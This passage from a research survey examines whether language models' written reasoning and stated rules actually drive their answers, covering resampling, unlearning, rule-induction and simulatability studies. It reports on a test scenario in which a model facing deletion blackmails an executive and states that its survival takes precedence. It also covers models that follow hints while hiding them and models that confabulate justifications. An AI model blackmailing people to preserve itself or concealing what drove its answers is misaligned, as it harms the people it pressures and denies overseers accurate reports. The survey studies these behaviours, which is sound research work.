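A large indirect effect means that the model's answer follows changes to the reasoning even when the question stays the same. On school mathematics problems, ChatGPT had an indirect effect of 56 percentage points and a direct effect of 1, while GPT-4, the stronger model, had an indirect effect of 21 and a direct effect of 30. On yes/no questions like the one about Poseidon, GPT-4's indirect effect was larger than its direct effect, at 40 points compared with 22. As in the arithmetic experiments of Fu and colleagues, the same model relied on its written reasoning to different degrees in different tasks.

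A tester can mix records and rules in the same way. Suppose that none of the seeds in the dark sprouted in a second table of 20 seeds, and the system's rule for that table is "seeds sprout only in the light". The system gives the watered seed in the dark a 0.90 chance of sprouting with the first table and its rule, and 0.10 with the second table and its rule. With the first table and the second rule it gives 0.82, and with the second table and the first rule it gives 0.18. Starting from the first table and its rule, changing only the rule lowers the prediction by 0.08, while changing only the table lowers it by 0.72, so most of the effect comes directly from the records rather than through the rule.

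The two effects add up to the total fall of 0.80 in this example, but they don't have to. A system might use a rule that agrees with its records but ignore one that conflicts with them. Neither swap would then show how much the rule normally contributes.

### Letting the model write the replacement

Another problem with edits is that the model might never have written the inserted text itself. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) call such edits off-policy in *Thought Branches*, and the objection resembles the off-distribution problem with erasure tests. They resample instead. A language model generates text partly at random, so it will write different sentences if a researcher restarts it many times from the same point. The researcher keeps the sentences with the desired meaning and compares the outcomes. All the runs share the same text up to that point, so any systematic difference must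 come from what the model wrote next.

In the main test case, a model handling a company's email learns that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. In some runs, it threatens to expose the affair. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into the model's reasoning to discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Handwritten sentences and sentences copied from other runs had almost no effect. Sentences that the model wrote itself at the same point had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the threats entirely. If the researchers had tested only handwritten edits, they could easily have concluded that the reasoning hardly mattered.

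Models also tend to restate deleted ideas. If a researcher removes a sentence about a plan, the model may write the same plan two sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer reappeared, and recorded how many attempts this took, before measuring the effect on the outcome.

Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four attempts, and their absence made almost no difference to whether the model made threats. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect. Macar and colleagues do not claim that self-preservation plays no part inside the model. They found that the written statements had little influence on what it did, which is what matters when testing a stated theory.

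*Thought Anchors* (2025) points out the related problem that many resampled sentences only reword the original. If these count as replacements, the test partly compares a sentence with itself, so it is better to count only sentences with a different meaning.

Macar and colleagues also used resampling for a kind of mediation analysis. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer, and selected 40 cases in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the first part of the model's reasoning in each case into a prompt without the hint, let the model finish, and repeated this with longer and longer parts. The more of the reasoning they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The reasoning therefore carried the hint's influence without mentioning the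 hint, which shows that reasoning can drive an answer even when it leaves out an important cause of that answer.

In the seed example, a tester could stop the system just before it states its theory and restart it 100 times. Some runs might produce the watering rule and others a rule about light. If the average prediction for the watered seed in the dark is 0.90 after the first rule and 0.15 after the second, the choice of rule has changed the prediction. But if the records clearly favour watering, the system may never write the rule about light, leaving the tester with nothing to compare. The method also takes a lot of computation, since Macar and colleagues ran 100 continuations for each sentence in the email scenario.

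### Removing content from the weights

A model can still use a fact, such as that metals conduct electricity, after the sentence stating it is deleted from the written reasoning. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, tried to remove such knowledge from the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

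In one experiment, researchers had a model write its reasoning, divided it into sentences, and further trained the model to make one sentence less likely. Then they asked the question again and had the model answer without writing any reasoning. If the answer changed, they took it as evidence that the model had been using the knowledge in that sentence. They repeated this for each sentence, starting from the original model each time. To check that the training had not damaged the model more broadly, they gave it 20 other questions from the same collection, and its answers stayed the same at least 94% of the time on average.

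On a collection of difficult school science questions, removing at least one sentence's content changed the answer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in 40% of cases, while inserting a mistake in the text changed it in 16%. Removal changed answers more often than inserted mistakes in most of the comparisons. One exception was a model called Phi-3 on yes/no questions, where removal changed 22% of answers and inserted mistakes changed 50%.

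Tutek and colleagues treat their figures as a lower limit, because a model may have several good reasons for an answer and keep the answer after losing one. They were also limited to questions that the model answered the same way with and without written reasoning. This excludes the questions where written reasoning changed the answer, which are those where the text most plausibly drives it.

This experiment tests whether an explanation is faithful more than whether it drives the answer. After the removal, the model answers without writing anything, so the written sentence can't produce the answer. If the answer changes, that shows the sentence described knowledge the model was using internally. The method would also be hard to apply to the seed rule, because the system could infer the rule again from the 20 records in the prompt.

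### How an edit can mislead

A model can detect an edit to its reasoning and correct it. In the study by von Recum and colleagues, models often responded to a false statement with "Wait" and then went back over the problem. They expressed doubt in about 15% of sentences in ordinary reasoning. This rate was far higher just after an edit and returned to normal within about five sentences. When the researchers edited the reasoning 30% of the way through and let each model continue, the smallest model solved 65% of the problems in most of its attempts. The strongest model did so for 99% of the problems, and for 97% when it continued the smallest model's edited reasoning. Recovery therefore depended mostly on the ability of the model that continued the reasoning.

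A model that repairs an edit must have processed the edited text, even though its unchanged answer makes the text seem to have had no influence. In *RFEval*, a model that spots the flaw in the inserted argument, explains it, and returns to its original answer would fail the test of influence because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed.

A tester can look for signs that the model repaired its corrupted reasoning. In experiments by von Recum and colleagues, inserting false facts made the reasoning of eight of the nine models 11% to 66% longer. If the answer stays the same but the reasoning gets much longer, the model may have corrected the error, so the unchanged answer is weak evidence that the text did not matter. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserts errors such as "3+4=6" and checks the rest of the reasoning separately from the final answer,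 which could also catch repairs that never appear in writing.

Not all models repair errors well. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) tested four open models with ordinary instruction training. They solved fewer than 40% of the problems, even when researchers showed them where the error was. Self-repair therefore complicates these tests more for models that have learned to reason at length.

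The opposite problem is that a model may follow whatever text it is given, including text that had no part in its original answer. Suppose the seed system scores 0.90 by counting, then writes a rule that it never uses. A tester replaces the rule with "seeds sprout only in the light", and the score drops to 0.20 because the system has learned to respond to instructions and claims in its prompt. The drop shows that the inserted theory can drive the system's predictions, but not that the original one did.

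The experiments with inserted hints are open to the same objection. The models changed their answers, and when researchers asked them why, they failed to acknowledge the inserted reasoning in more than 90% of the cases with the most extreme hints. This is good evidence that text inserted into a model's reasoning can affect its answer, but it does not establish how much the model's own reasoning had contributed before researchers inserted the hints.

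A tester could check for obedience by placing the same false rule elsewhere in the prompt, as a remark from a stranger. If the prediction falls just as far, the system is responding to claims in general. Resampling is a better check when possible, because the system itself wrote every theory being compared. The computation before the theory is also the same in each run, so an answer the system had already chosen can't explain a difference between the predictions.

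A model may have chosen its answer before it starts to write. Researchers test for this with a probe, a small program trained to read information from a model's internal activity. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied models that decide whether to call an outside tool. Using a probe, they could sometimes read the decision before the model had written any reasoning. When they altered the internal activity associated with the decision, they changed what the models did in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and task. The models then often wrote reasoning that justified the new decision.

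*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked for a haiku about a quark and the researchers injected the concept of antibiotics. The model's reasoning included a correction that the user had never made, and the model wrote about antibiotics. A person reading the reasoning would have thought the imaginary correction caused the change of topic.

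Models seem to decide early more often on easy questions. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), probes could detect the final answer to exam questions near the start of the reasoning, well before a reader of the text could have identified it. On harder questions, the internal signal and the written reasoning developed together. This agrees with what Lanham and colleagues found about task difficulty.

However, the answer a probe reads may be one the model is about to write, rather than one it has decided on. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports that in one set of experiments, a probe could not read the final answer 16 tokens (short pieces of text) before the model first wrote it in its conclusion, but could read it with a score of 0.857 one token before. In *Why2Speak* (2026), where a model can choose not to act, a probe could hardly read the decision until three-quarters of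 the way through the reasoning, but could read it almost perfectly at the end. Cutting that reasoning off halfway is a fair test, because the model had apparently not yet decided.

When a model settles on its answer early, an edit to its written reasoning that leaves the answer unchanged correctly shows that the text was not driving the answer to that question. The same may not hold for harder questions. Results are more confusing when a model settles early but also follows inserted text, because an edit then changes its prediction substantially even though its original theory had no effect.

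### The share of the implied shift

These experiments suggest how to test a stated theory by replacing it. The measure below applies the idea of a known target to probabilities. It is an adaptation and does not come from Somov and colleagues. As before, D is the data, T the system's theory and q the query. T′ is the replacement theory, and p*(T′, q) is the probability that it implies:

share of the implied shift = [p(D, T, q) − p(D, T′, q)] / [p(D, T, q) − p*(T′, q)]

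The system gave the watered seed in the dark a 0.90 probability of sprouting. A tester replaces its rule with "seeds sprout only in the light", which implies a probability of about 0.10, allowing for occasional exceptions. If the system relied entirely on the rule, its prediction would fall by 0.80. It falls by 0.08, to 0.82, which is a tenth of the implied shift (0.08/0.80 = 0.10).

A share of 1 means the prediction has moved all the way to what the replacement implies, and a share of 0 means it has not moved. If the prediction rises to 0.94, the share is −0.05, because the prediction has moved away from what the replacement implies. A measure that recorded only the amount of change would count this as a small influence.

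The direction in which a prediction moves also helps to separate influence from confusion. An unexpected rule might make the system unsure and push its prediction towards 0.50, which would look like a share of one half. To rule this out, the tester needs a case in which following the theory should make the system more confident. Suppose the system predicts 0.70 for a seed watered every other day, and a replacement rule that any watering is enough might imply 0.95. Using the rule would raise the prediction, whereas confusion would lower it.

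The change in a prediction should be compared with the change that the replacement rule implies. Suppose the predicted probability that a watered seed will sprout falls from 0.90 to 0.82 after the rule is replaced. If the new rule is "four in five watered seeds sprout", it implies 0.80, so the fall is 0.8 of the implied shift and is strong evidence of influence. The same fall would be weak evidence if the new rule implied a much lower probability. A test that counted only changed verdicts would miss the influence in both cases, because 0.82 still means that the seed will probably sprout.

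Theories in words rarely contain a number, so the tester has to decide what prediction the replacement implies. For the light rule, the choice matters little, since the share would be 0.09 if the replacement implied 0 and 0.13 if it implied 0.30. But if the implied prediction is close to the original one, a small error in it can change the share a lot, so the replacement should imply a clearly different prediction.

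The replacement theory should also fit the data. If several seeds in the table sprouted in the dark, the records contradict "seeds sprout only in the light", and a low share may just mean that the system detected the conflict and discounted the theory. But if all ten watered seeds stood in the light, "watered seeds sprout only in the light" fits the records as well as the original rule does. The system then has no evidence against the new theory, so a low share is harder to explain as self-repair.

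Even a well-chosen replacement changes the wording as well as the meaning, so the control is a paraphrase that keeps the meaning, such as "daily watering makes seeds sprout, in light or darkness". It should leave the prediction at 0.90. If the prediction falls to 0.87, then 0.03 of the earlier fall may have come from rewording alone. The share measured from 0.87 is 0.05/0.77, or about 0.06. If the paraphrase alone lowered the prediction to 0.82, we would have no evidence that the meaning of the rule mattered.

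Paraphrasing a model's reasoning can lower its accuracy. In the experiments of von Recum and colleagues, it did so more consistently than any other edit, including the insertion of false facts. They checked 100 of the paraphrases by hand to confirm that the meaning had survived. But the rewording had cut the share of sentences expressing doubt from about 15% to 7%, and the models then continued in the same confident style and corrected themselves less. A tester should therefore use several paraphrases and match their tone to the original. The same person or model should write both the paraphrases and the replacements, so that the two differ only in meaning.

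Editing a theory, unlike editing a chain of thought for one question, also lets us check whether only the relevant predictions change. The light rule should lower the prediction for a watered seed in the dark, but it gives no reason to lower it for one in the light. If the first prediction falls from 0.90 to 0.30 and the second stays at 0.90, the changes follow the content of the new rule. If both fall to 0.30, the edit has probably made the system less confident about seeds in general.

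## Experiments in which a model states a rule and then applies it

In the experiments that come closest to testing a stated theory, researchers show a model some labelled examples, ask it to state the rule behind them, and have it label new cases. They then work out which labels the stated rule implies and count how often the model's labels match.

Suppose the seed system states "seeds sprout when watered daily, whatever the light" and then predicts what will happen to 40 new seeds, 20 of which are watered daily. A short program applies the rule, predicting that the watered seeds will sprout and the others won't. If the system's predictions match the program's for 38 of the 40 seeds, the agreement is 95%. This score doesn't depend on what the seeds actually do, so the system could follow its rule every time and still be wrong about half of them.

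The score depends on how someone turns the rule into labels. The seed rule doesn't mention unwatered seeds, so the programmer had to assume that they fail to sprout. *ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark of grid puzzles, uses code to apply rules because rules in ordinary language are often ambiguous or inconsistent. But some of its rules are hard to express in code. A human annotator can apply those rules, but may interpret a vague one generously after seeing the model's answer.

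### Classifying without being able to state the rule

A model can learn to classify correctly and still be unable to state its rule. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, tested this with ArticulateRules, a collection of tasks based on 29 kinds of simple rule. Each input was a string of five words or digits, and the model had to learn from labelled examples to tell whether the string fitted a rule such as "contains the word 'lizard'". The models they tested are now several generations old, but the design is still useful because they made sure that a model's behaviour was close to a known rule before asking it to state one.

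GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, reached 90% accuracy on only five of the 29 kinds of rule, so the researchers trained it further on labelled examples. They kept the ten kinds on which it then made no mistakes. Next they trained it on inputs altered to reveal whether it was using a similar but wrong rule, for instance by replacing "cat" with "gato" or misspelling "receive". It then exceeded 90% accuracy on both ordinary and altered inputs for all ten kinds.

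When Sherburn and colleagues asked this model to state its rule, it was wrong on all 200 test items, even though they would have accepted any rule that described what the model did. After they trained it on correct explanations of the other rules, it still never stated the right rule for seven of the ten kinds of rule, and it was right more than 15% of the time for only one. It did somewhat better at choosing between two written rules, where similar training brought it above chance on nine of the ten kinds. GPT-4, with examples in its prompt and no extra training, stated the rule correctly 72% of the time for the three kinds it classified best.

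GPT-3 couldn't write a correct rule, so its correct labels can't have come from a written one. It went directly from the examples to the labels. However, the known rule only approximated what the model was doing. When the researchers left one type of alteration out of the training and then tested the model on it, accuracy stayed above 90% for only three of the ten rules. There may be no short rule that such a model could correctly give for its labels.

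Even success on this test would not have shown that a model's explanation was faithful. Sherburn and colleagues call success necessary but insufficient, since a model may state the right rule merely because it is the most likely text to follow the examples. They also point out that a model could be using the rule "contains the word 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", which nobody would notice unless a test happened to include the made-up word.

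### Stating a rule without being able to apply it

Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, found the opposite gap. They had GPT-4 propose rules for four sets of puzzles. A program checked up to five candidate rules against the examples and returned the best rule's mistakes to GPT-4, which then revised that rule. This continued for at most three rounds. They then compared how well a program and GPT-4 itself applied the final rule to new cases. The table gives the share of new cases each got right, along with GPT-4's score when it answered directly from the examples without stating a rule.

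| Puzzles | GPT-4 answers directly | A program applies GPT-4's rule | GPT-4 applies its own rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which objects set off a machine | 64.0% | 82.5% | 77.8% |
| Translating a made-up language | 61.7% | 93.3% | 67.6% |
| Transforming lists of numbers | 65.1% | 71.2% | 65.8% |
| Transforming small grids | 33.1% | 18.7% | 10.8% |

GPT-4 applied the rules it had written less accurately than the program did on all four sets. The gap is clearest in the made-up language under a stricter score that counts a task as solved only if all ten new translations are right. Using GPT-4's rules, the program solved 85% of the tasks and GPT-4 solved none. Telling GPT-4 to reason step by step, or taking a majority vote over several attempts, did not close the gap.

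These scores compare answers with the correct ones, not with the model's own answers, so they don't directly measure whether a stated rule drove the model's answers. The grid puzzles still provide indirect evidence. GPT-4 got 33.1% of the new grids right when it answered directly, but only 10.8% when it worked from the rule it had written. Many of its correct direct answers must have come from something other than the rules it could state.

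The gap in applying rules has since narrowed. *OdysseyArena* (2026), which tests models in long interactive tasks, reports that leading models succeed almost every time when given the rules of an environment but do much worse when they must discover them. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) finds that models struggle to infer a rule of grammar from sample sentences even when they don't have to apply it. When models could not recognize the language, they defaulted to the most common pattern among the world's languages, so the rule a model states may depend little on the examples it was given.

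This changes how to interpret a mismatch between a model's stated rule and its answers. In 2023, the model could easily have been trying to follow its rule and failing. A current model given a simple rule more likely answered directly, without applying the rule.

### How often answers follow the stated rule

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) made the comparison most directly in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*. They adapted a psychology experiment in which people learn what a made-up adjective such as "wudsy" means. The learner sees a few shapes of different colours and sizes, decides which are wudsy, and then sees the right labels. This repeats for 25 sets, or about 75 objects. Before labelling each new set, GPT-4 had to state its current best guess at the rule.

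In 34 of the experiment's 112 rules, called simple here, the label depended only on the object itself, as in "circle or blue". The other 78, called relational, mostly concerned the object's relation to the rest of its set, as in "the only blue object". Another language model translated GPT-4's statements into code. The researchers hand-checked the translations for all the simple rules and for 16 randomly chosen relational ones.

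The comparison was a Bayesian model, a program that weights many candidate rules by how well each fits the labels so far, then combines their predictions using those weights. The rule with the most weight counted as the model's stated rule.

| Rules | System | Stated rule agrees with the system's own labels | Stated rule fits the labels seen so far | Final rule is equivalent to the true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
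| Simple | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 90.1% | 44.1% |
| Simple | Bayesian model | 90.2% | 95.7% | 82.4% |
| Relational | GPT-4 | 95.5% | 76.6% | 0% |
| Relational | Bayesian model | 89.6% | 88.9% | 22.7% |

For relational rules, the first two percentages come from the sample of 16 and the last from all 78.

GPT-4 almost always labelled objects as its stated rule implied, even though the rule was often wrong. When the true rule was relational, it tended to list features of the objects labelled "wudsy" so far. For example, when the true rule was "same color as another object", its final rule was a list of circles and triangles of various sizes that fitted only 39% of the known labels.

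Agreement between a model's stated rule and its labels is more informative when the rule is poor, because a rule and labels that are both nearly always right can hardly disagree. On relational rules, GPT-4's stated rules fitted about 77% of the earlier labels, and its own labels were right about 69% of the time over the last quarter of the objects. If the two sets of errors had been unrelated, the rule and the labels would have agreed on about 60% of objects (0.77 × 0.69 + 0.23 × 0.31). This estimate is rough because the two percentages come from different samples of rules, but the observed agreement was far higher, at 95.5%, so GPT-4 mostly made the mistakes that its rule implied.

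The high agreement between GPT-4's rules and its labels makes it unlikely that GPT-4 labelled the objects by one process and composed its rules by an unrelated one, but it doesn't show that the written rule produced the labels. Loo and colleagues take the agreement as evidence that the rule and the labels stem from a common internal representation, a pattern Bao and colleagues call a common cause.

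The Bayesian model is a useful check on the measure because its predictions come from rules by construction. Its stated rule agreed with its labels only about 90% of the time, less often than GPT-4's did. The researchers attribute this to noise that the model's original designers built in to imitate human error. The rule with the most weight can also disagree with the label when several other rules together outweigh it. So a system that always relies on rules can score 90%, and ranking systems by agreement doesn't show which one relies more on its rules.

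One other comparison in the study comes close to an intervention. When GPT-4 did not have to state a rule, it correctly labelled 98.7% of the last quarter of objects under simple rules and 73.7% under relational ones. When it had to state a rule first, it got 93.4% and 68.7% right. This requirement may have made its labels less accurate. But the instructions also differed between the two experiments, and nobody gave GPT-4 a different rule to see whether its labels would change to match.

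Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, found similar agreement in newer models. They gave OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a set of 480 grid puzzles, each with a few demonstrations of a transformation. The models had to state a rule in words and return the transformed test grid. The researchers compared rules and grids by hand, and in over 90% of the cases they examined, the grid followed the rule, whether or not it was correct.

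In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the code number of their colour, and remove the first two. This happens to fit the demonstrations, but Gemini's grid for the test case was wrong. Someone who had read the rule could have predicted the mistake, which is what an inspector hopes a stated theory will make possible.

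In the same experiment, when the models received the puzzles as images, they often stated the intended rule but returned a wrong grid. They had trouble making out even the size of the grid, so they may have been applying the rule to a grid they had misread. A program that applied the rule to the real grid would count these cases as disagreements, even if the model had followed its rule.

### What high agreement leaves open

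A model that chose its answers first and then wrote a rule to fit them could also reach 95%. Loo and colleagues' design doesn't exclude this, since the new objects were already in the prompt when GPT-4 wrote its rule. A tester can rule it out by withholding the new cases until the model has written its rule, but the rule and the answers could still have a common cause.

She can learn more by choosing cases in which applying the rule and comparing directly with the records lead to different answers. Suppose that only one of the watered seeds in the table stood in the dark, and that it was the one that failed to sprout. The system's rule, that watered seeds sprout "whatever the light", overlooks this. For a new watered seed in the dark, the rule implies that it will sprout, but a system that looks for the most similar record would predict that it won't. She would learn more about which method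 the system uses from a few such seeds than from a hundred watered seeds in the light, for which both methods make the same prediction.

If the system's predictions for the seeds in the dark follow its stated rule, it is probably not matching records. To find out whether it uses the written rule, we would have to edit the rule and see whether the predictions change.

### Whether better rules go with better answers

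*HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compares how well models state a rule with how well they perform. In its text adventure, a warrior must defeat a guardian with the right weapon, which depends on the guardian's class and role. The game never explains this rule, so a player has to work it out from accounts of earlier adventures. Other versions hide a required step, such as a ritual that must come before a purchase. The researchers scored six models on how efficiently they won. Separately, they asked each model to describe the hidden rule and graded the description from 0 to 2.

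The two scores had a correlation of 0.54 across 48 combinations of model and task, where 1 would mean that both scores ranked the combinations identically. The correlation was 0.85 for the seven people who played. Among models, it was strongest for the hidden weapon rules, at 0.72, and weak for the hidden procedures, at 0.36.

In many cases, the models seem to have won without knowing the rule. Some scored close to zero on describing it but still played better than people who had missed it. Zheng and colleagues traced part of this to copying. There were few weapons to choose from, so a player could do fairly well by picking one that had appeared in the earlier accounts. On one task, the models' success followed the odds of winning this way more closely than it followed the amount of information about the rule.

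The researchers also varied the number of accounts. On most tasks, success rose until there were just enough accounts to determine the rule, and levelled off when the models received twice as many. Compared with the correlation, this is better evidence that the models were extracting something like the rule. But the researchers changed the data rather than the stated rule, so the result would look the same whether the models relied on the rule they stated or on something they never wrote down.

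Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction*, make a stronger causal claim, that inducing the correct rule leads directly to better performance. They trained a small model that handles both images and text to state the rule behind a few examples before it answers. In a typical task, the model sees pictures of two numbers with a result and has to work out which operation connects them. Over eight sets of such tasks, the base model averaged 49.7% when it answered directly, and the trained model averaged 72.3%.

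Part of that gain has little to do with rules. A version that learned only by trial and error, with a reward for correct answers after free-form thinking, reached 68.2% without any worked examples of rule induction. Li and colleagues base the link between rules and answers on a comparison of four models. A larger language model judged whether each stated rule matched the true one, and the models with better rules also gave better answers.

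This correlation could reflect general ability. A stronger model reads the pictures more accurately, notices more patterns and writes more clearly, so it will state better rules and give better answers even if neither depends on the other. Comparing tasks within a single model would remove the differences between models but not those between tasks, since an obvious pattern makes it easier both to state the rule and to guess the answer without it. To test whether the stated rule affects the answer, the researchers would have to change the rule while keeping the model and task fixed, and they do not report doing this.

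### Predicting with a rule and without one

*Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024) provides evidence that predicting an answer directly sometimes works better than working through a rule, so good answers alone may not suggest that a model used one. The researchers trained two neural networks with the same architecture on the same grid puzzles. One wrote a program to explain the demonstrations, and the program then produced the answer. The other predicted the answer grid directly. The two networks solved different test problems. Writing a program worked better for exact calculations and for combining several ideas, while direct prediction worked better for looser visual patterns.

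Qiu and colleagues got similar results. Having the model state a rule and then apply it raised accuracy on the made-up language but lowered it on the small grids. *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) reports that on a set of language puzzles, having a model state a rule and repeatedly refine it often gave worse results than asking directly for the answer. It suggests that putting a pattern into words loses subtle details, and that each revision loses more.

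Li and colleagues' results show a similar effect. Their base model scored about 50% when it answered directly, but it averaged about 40% over the same tasks when prompted to find the rule first, and about 23% when prompted just to think before answering. Stating the rule helped only after training.

A capable system has reason to keep both ways of solving problems, with and without a rule, and to use whichever works better for the problem. If its output format always requires a rule, the rule may drive its answers on puzzles about exact quantities but not on puzzles about visual resemblance. Averaging the agreement between rules and answers across all puzzles would hide this difference, so a tester should report agreement separately for each kind of problem. It would also help to include some problems that are hard to solve without a rule and others whose rule is hard to put into words.

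### Scoring a theory against the world

Many studies of stated theories instead test whether the theory predicts what actually happens. In HypoGeniC (2024), a language model proposes hypotheses from labelled examples and keeps those that help label further examples correctly. Theorizer (2026) is a system that writes scientific theories from published papers, and its makers compare the theories' predictions with the results of other research. Predictive accuracy matters a great deal to someone who wants to use a theory, whoever or whatever wrote it.

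Real outcomes can show whether a stated rule is true, but not whether the model used it. In the wudsy experiment, GPT-4's relational rules would match the real outcomes poorly, but they nearly always agreed with the labels GPT-4 itself predicted.

Qiu and colleagues, in their experiments, and Li and colleagues, in their four-model comparison, both score stated rules against the truth. When a paper reports only that a system's stated rules are accurate, readers can easily mistake this for evidence that the rules drive the system's predictions. The evaluator's own knowledge may also contribute to a high score, so re-derivation tests need a baseline in which the evaluator is given no theory.

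To teach their model to state rules, Li and colleagues collected many written solutions and kept those in which both the rule and the final answer were correct. In a later stage, they rewarded the model for correct answers in the required format. Both steps encourage correct answers, and the first also encourages correct rules, but neither checks whether the model would have answered differently if it had written a different rule.

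## Re-derivation tests: set-up, scoring and studies with people

Unlike an intervention test, a re-derivation test leaves the system and its theory unchanged. It measures how often an evaluator who has read the theory agrees with the system's predictions. Researchers use "simulatability" to mean how well an observer can predict a system's outputs with the help of an explanation. Most simulatability experiments study explanations of single answers, so a tester has to adapt the methods to a general theory.

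### Setting up the test

Suppose the seed system, given its 20 records, states that seeds sprout when watered daily, whatever the light. The tester saves this text before she draws any queries. If the system had the ten queries in advance, it could list its ten answers as its "theory", and any evaluator would match them all. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that three earlier studies had people predict the same cases that the explanations described. Some explanations make this trivial, such as LIME's, which come with the model's predicted probability. Hase and Bansal used different cases for explaining and testing.

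The tester then draws her queries and records the system's predictions. The evaluator, here a student, must see only the theory and the queries, not the predictions or the 20 records. If he saw the records, he could arrive at the system's answers by counting the sprouted seeds instead of using the theory, and his success would not be evidence about the theory.

The student also has to answer the same queries without the theory, which gives a no-theory baseline. He may already expect watered seeds to do better than dry ones, and *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) describes how hard it is to ensure that people predict from an explanation and not from their knowledge of the world. The baseline measures how well the student does with that knowledge alone, though it doesn't stop him from using it when he has the theory.

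People can't forget a theory on demand after reading it, so the baseline has to come first or involve different people. If the same person makes predictions before and after reading the theory, some of the improvement may come from practice. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) avoided both problems in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. Three of them acted as evaluators, and they divided up the cases so that nobody saw the same one in two conditions.

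Finally, the tester compares the student's predictions with the system's predictions, not with what the seeds actually do. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), the person has to reproduce the model's output "regardless of the true output". If the tester scored predictions against the actual outcomes, a true theory would pass whichever system stated it.

This doesn't fully solve the problem, because most of an accurate system's predictions are true. A student who ignored the theory and predicted what seeds actually do would still match the system most of the time. Hase and Bansal therefore chose their test cases so that the model was wrong on half of them. Someone who always gave the true answer would then match the model only 50% of the time.

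### New cases and changed cases

In forward simulation, the evaluator gets a new case and predicts the system's output. In counterfactual simulation, the evaluator sees a case, the system's answer and an explanation of that answer, then predicts the system's answer to a changed version of the case. A forward query about the seeds would describe a seed the system has not seen. A counterfactual query would start from the watered seed in the dark, which the system expects to sprout, and ask the evaluator what the system would predict if nobody watered it.

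The 2017 paper described a slightly different task for counterfactual simulation, in which people work out what change would produce a desired output. Hase and Bansal had people predict the output for a change they were given, which is easier to run on many cases.

Forward simulation is the more natural test of a stated theory, because a theory should cover new cases. Counterfactual simulation examines one prediction more closely, but the evaluator may just repeat the model's original answer. To make this strategy useless, Hase and Bansal chose changes to the input so that the model kept its answer only half the time.

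The size of the change matters too. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Mayne, Kang and colleagues argue that changing one detail at a time cannot show whether an explanation captures how several details combine, and that random edits often produce nonsense. A change that goes too far tests the model's other beliefs. In an example they take from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), a model reasons that a hummingbird outweighs a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. The follow-up question asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Predicting the model's answer from its explanation also requires knowing how much it believes a dollar bill weighs. Mayne and colleagues took their changed cases from real records that differed from the original in at most two features, such as a patient's age.

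### Scoring ten seeds

The simplest score is the gain, which is the evaluator's agreement with the system when he has the theory minus his agreement when he does not. If a is the share of queries on which they agree:

gain = a(with theory) − a(without theory)

normalized gain = gain / [1 − a(without theory)]

Mayne and colleagues introduced the normalized version because an evaluator who already does well has little room to improve. It gives the share of the evaluator's remaining errors that the explanation removes. A value of 1 means the explanation removed them all, and a negative value means the evaluator made more errors with the explanation than without it.

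Suppose the tester asks about ten seeds and counts any probability above 0.50 as a prediction that the seed will sprout. Without the theory, the student matches the system on seven. He wrongly assumes that it expects two watered seeds in the dark to fail, and he misses a watered seed in the light that the system, for some reason, expects to fail. With the theory, he gets the two seeds in the dark right, but he now reads "daily" strictly and predicts that a seed watered every other day will fail, while the system expects it to sprout. He now matches the system on eight. The gain is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, and the normalized gain is 0.1/0.3, or one third.

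The one-third reduction in remaining errors rests on a net change of one seed. The theory improved the outcome for two seeds and worsened it for one. If a useless theory had changed three outcomes at random, it would have improved at least two of them half of the time. With 100 seeds and the same proportions, there would be 20 improvements and 10 new errors, and a useless theory would do that well only about 5% of the time.

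The normalized gain is particularly unstable when the baseline is high. If the student had matched on nine seeds without the theory, matching on one more with it would have given a normalized gain of 1, and matching on one fewer would have given −1. Mayne and colleagues warn about this instability and advise choosing evaluators and queries with it in mind.

Counting matches also discards information, since the seed system gives probabilities. The tester could ask the student for probabilities too and measure how far they are from the system's. If the system gives a seed 0.90, and the student gives it 0.60 without the theory and 0.80 with it, the distance shrinks from 0.30 to 0.10. A count of matches would show no improvement, because both the student's estimates are above 0.50.

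### Explanations that give away the answer

Many systems write a new explanation for every answer, so the tester cannot set the wording before drawing the queries. The explanation may then leak the answer, as "this watered seed will sprout in the dark" does. Leakage is common even when people write the explanations. Hase and colleagues estimated that about 85% of human explanations leaked the answer for a set of commonsense questions, and about 97% for a set of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other.

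They did not regard leakage as a fault in itself, because a good explanation often makes its conclusion obvious. Their concern was that leaking explanations would swamp the score. They used a language model as the evaluator and called an explanation leaking if the evaluator could name the system's answer from the explanation alone, without the question. Their leakage-adjusted simulatability, or LAS, averages the gain separately over leaking and non-leaking cases and gives the two groups equal weight:

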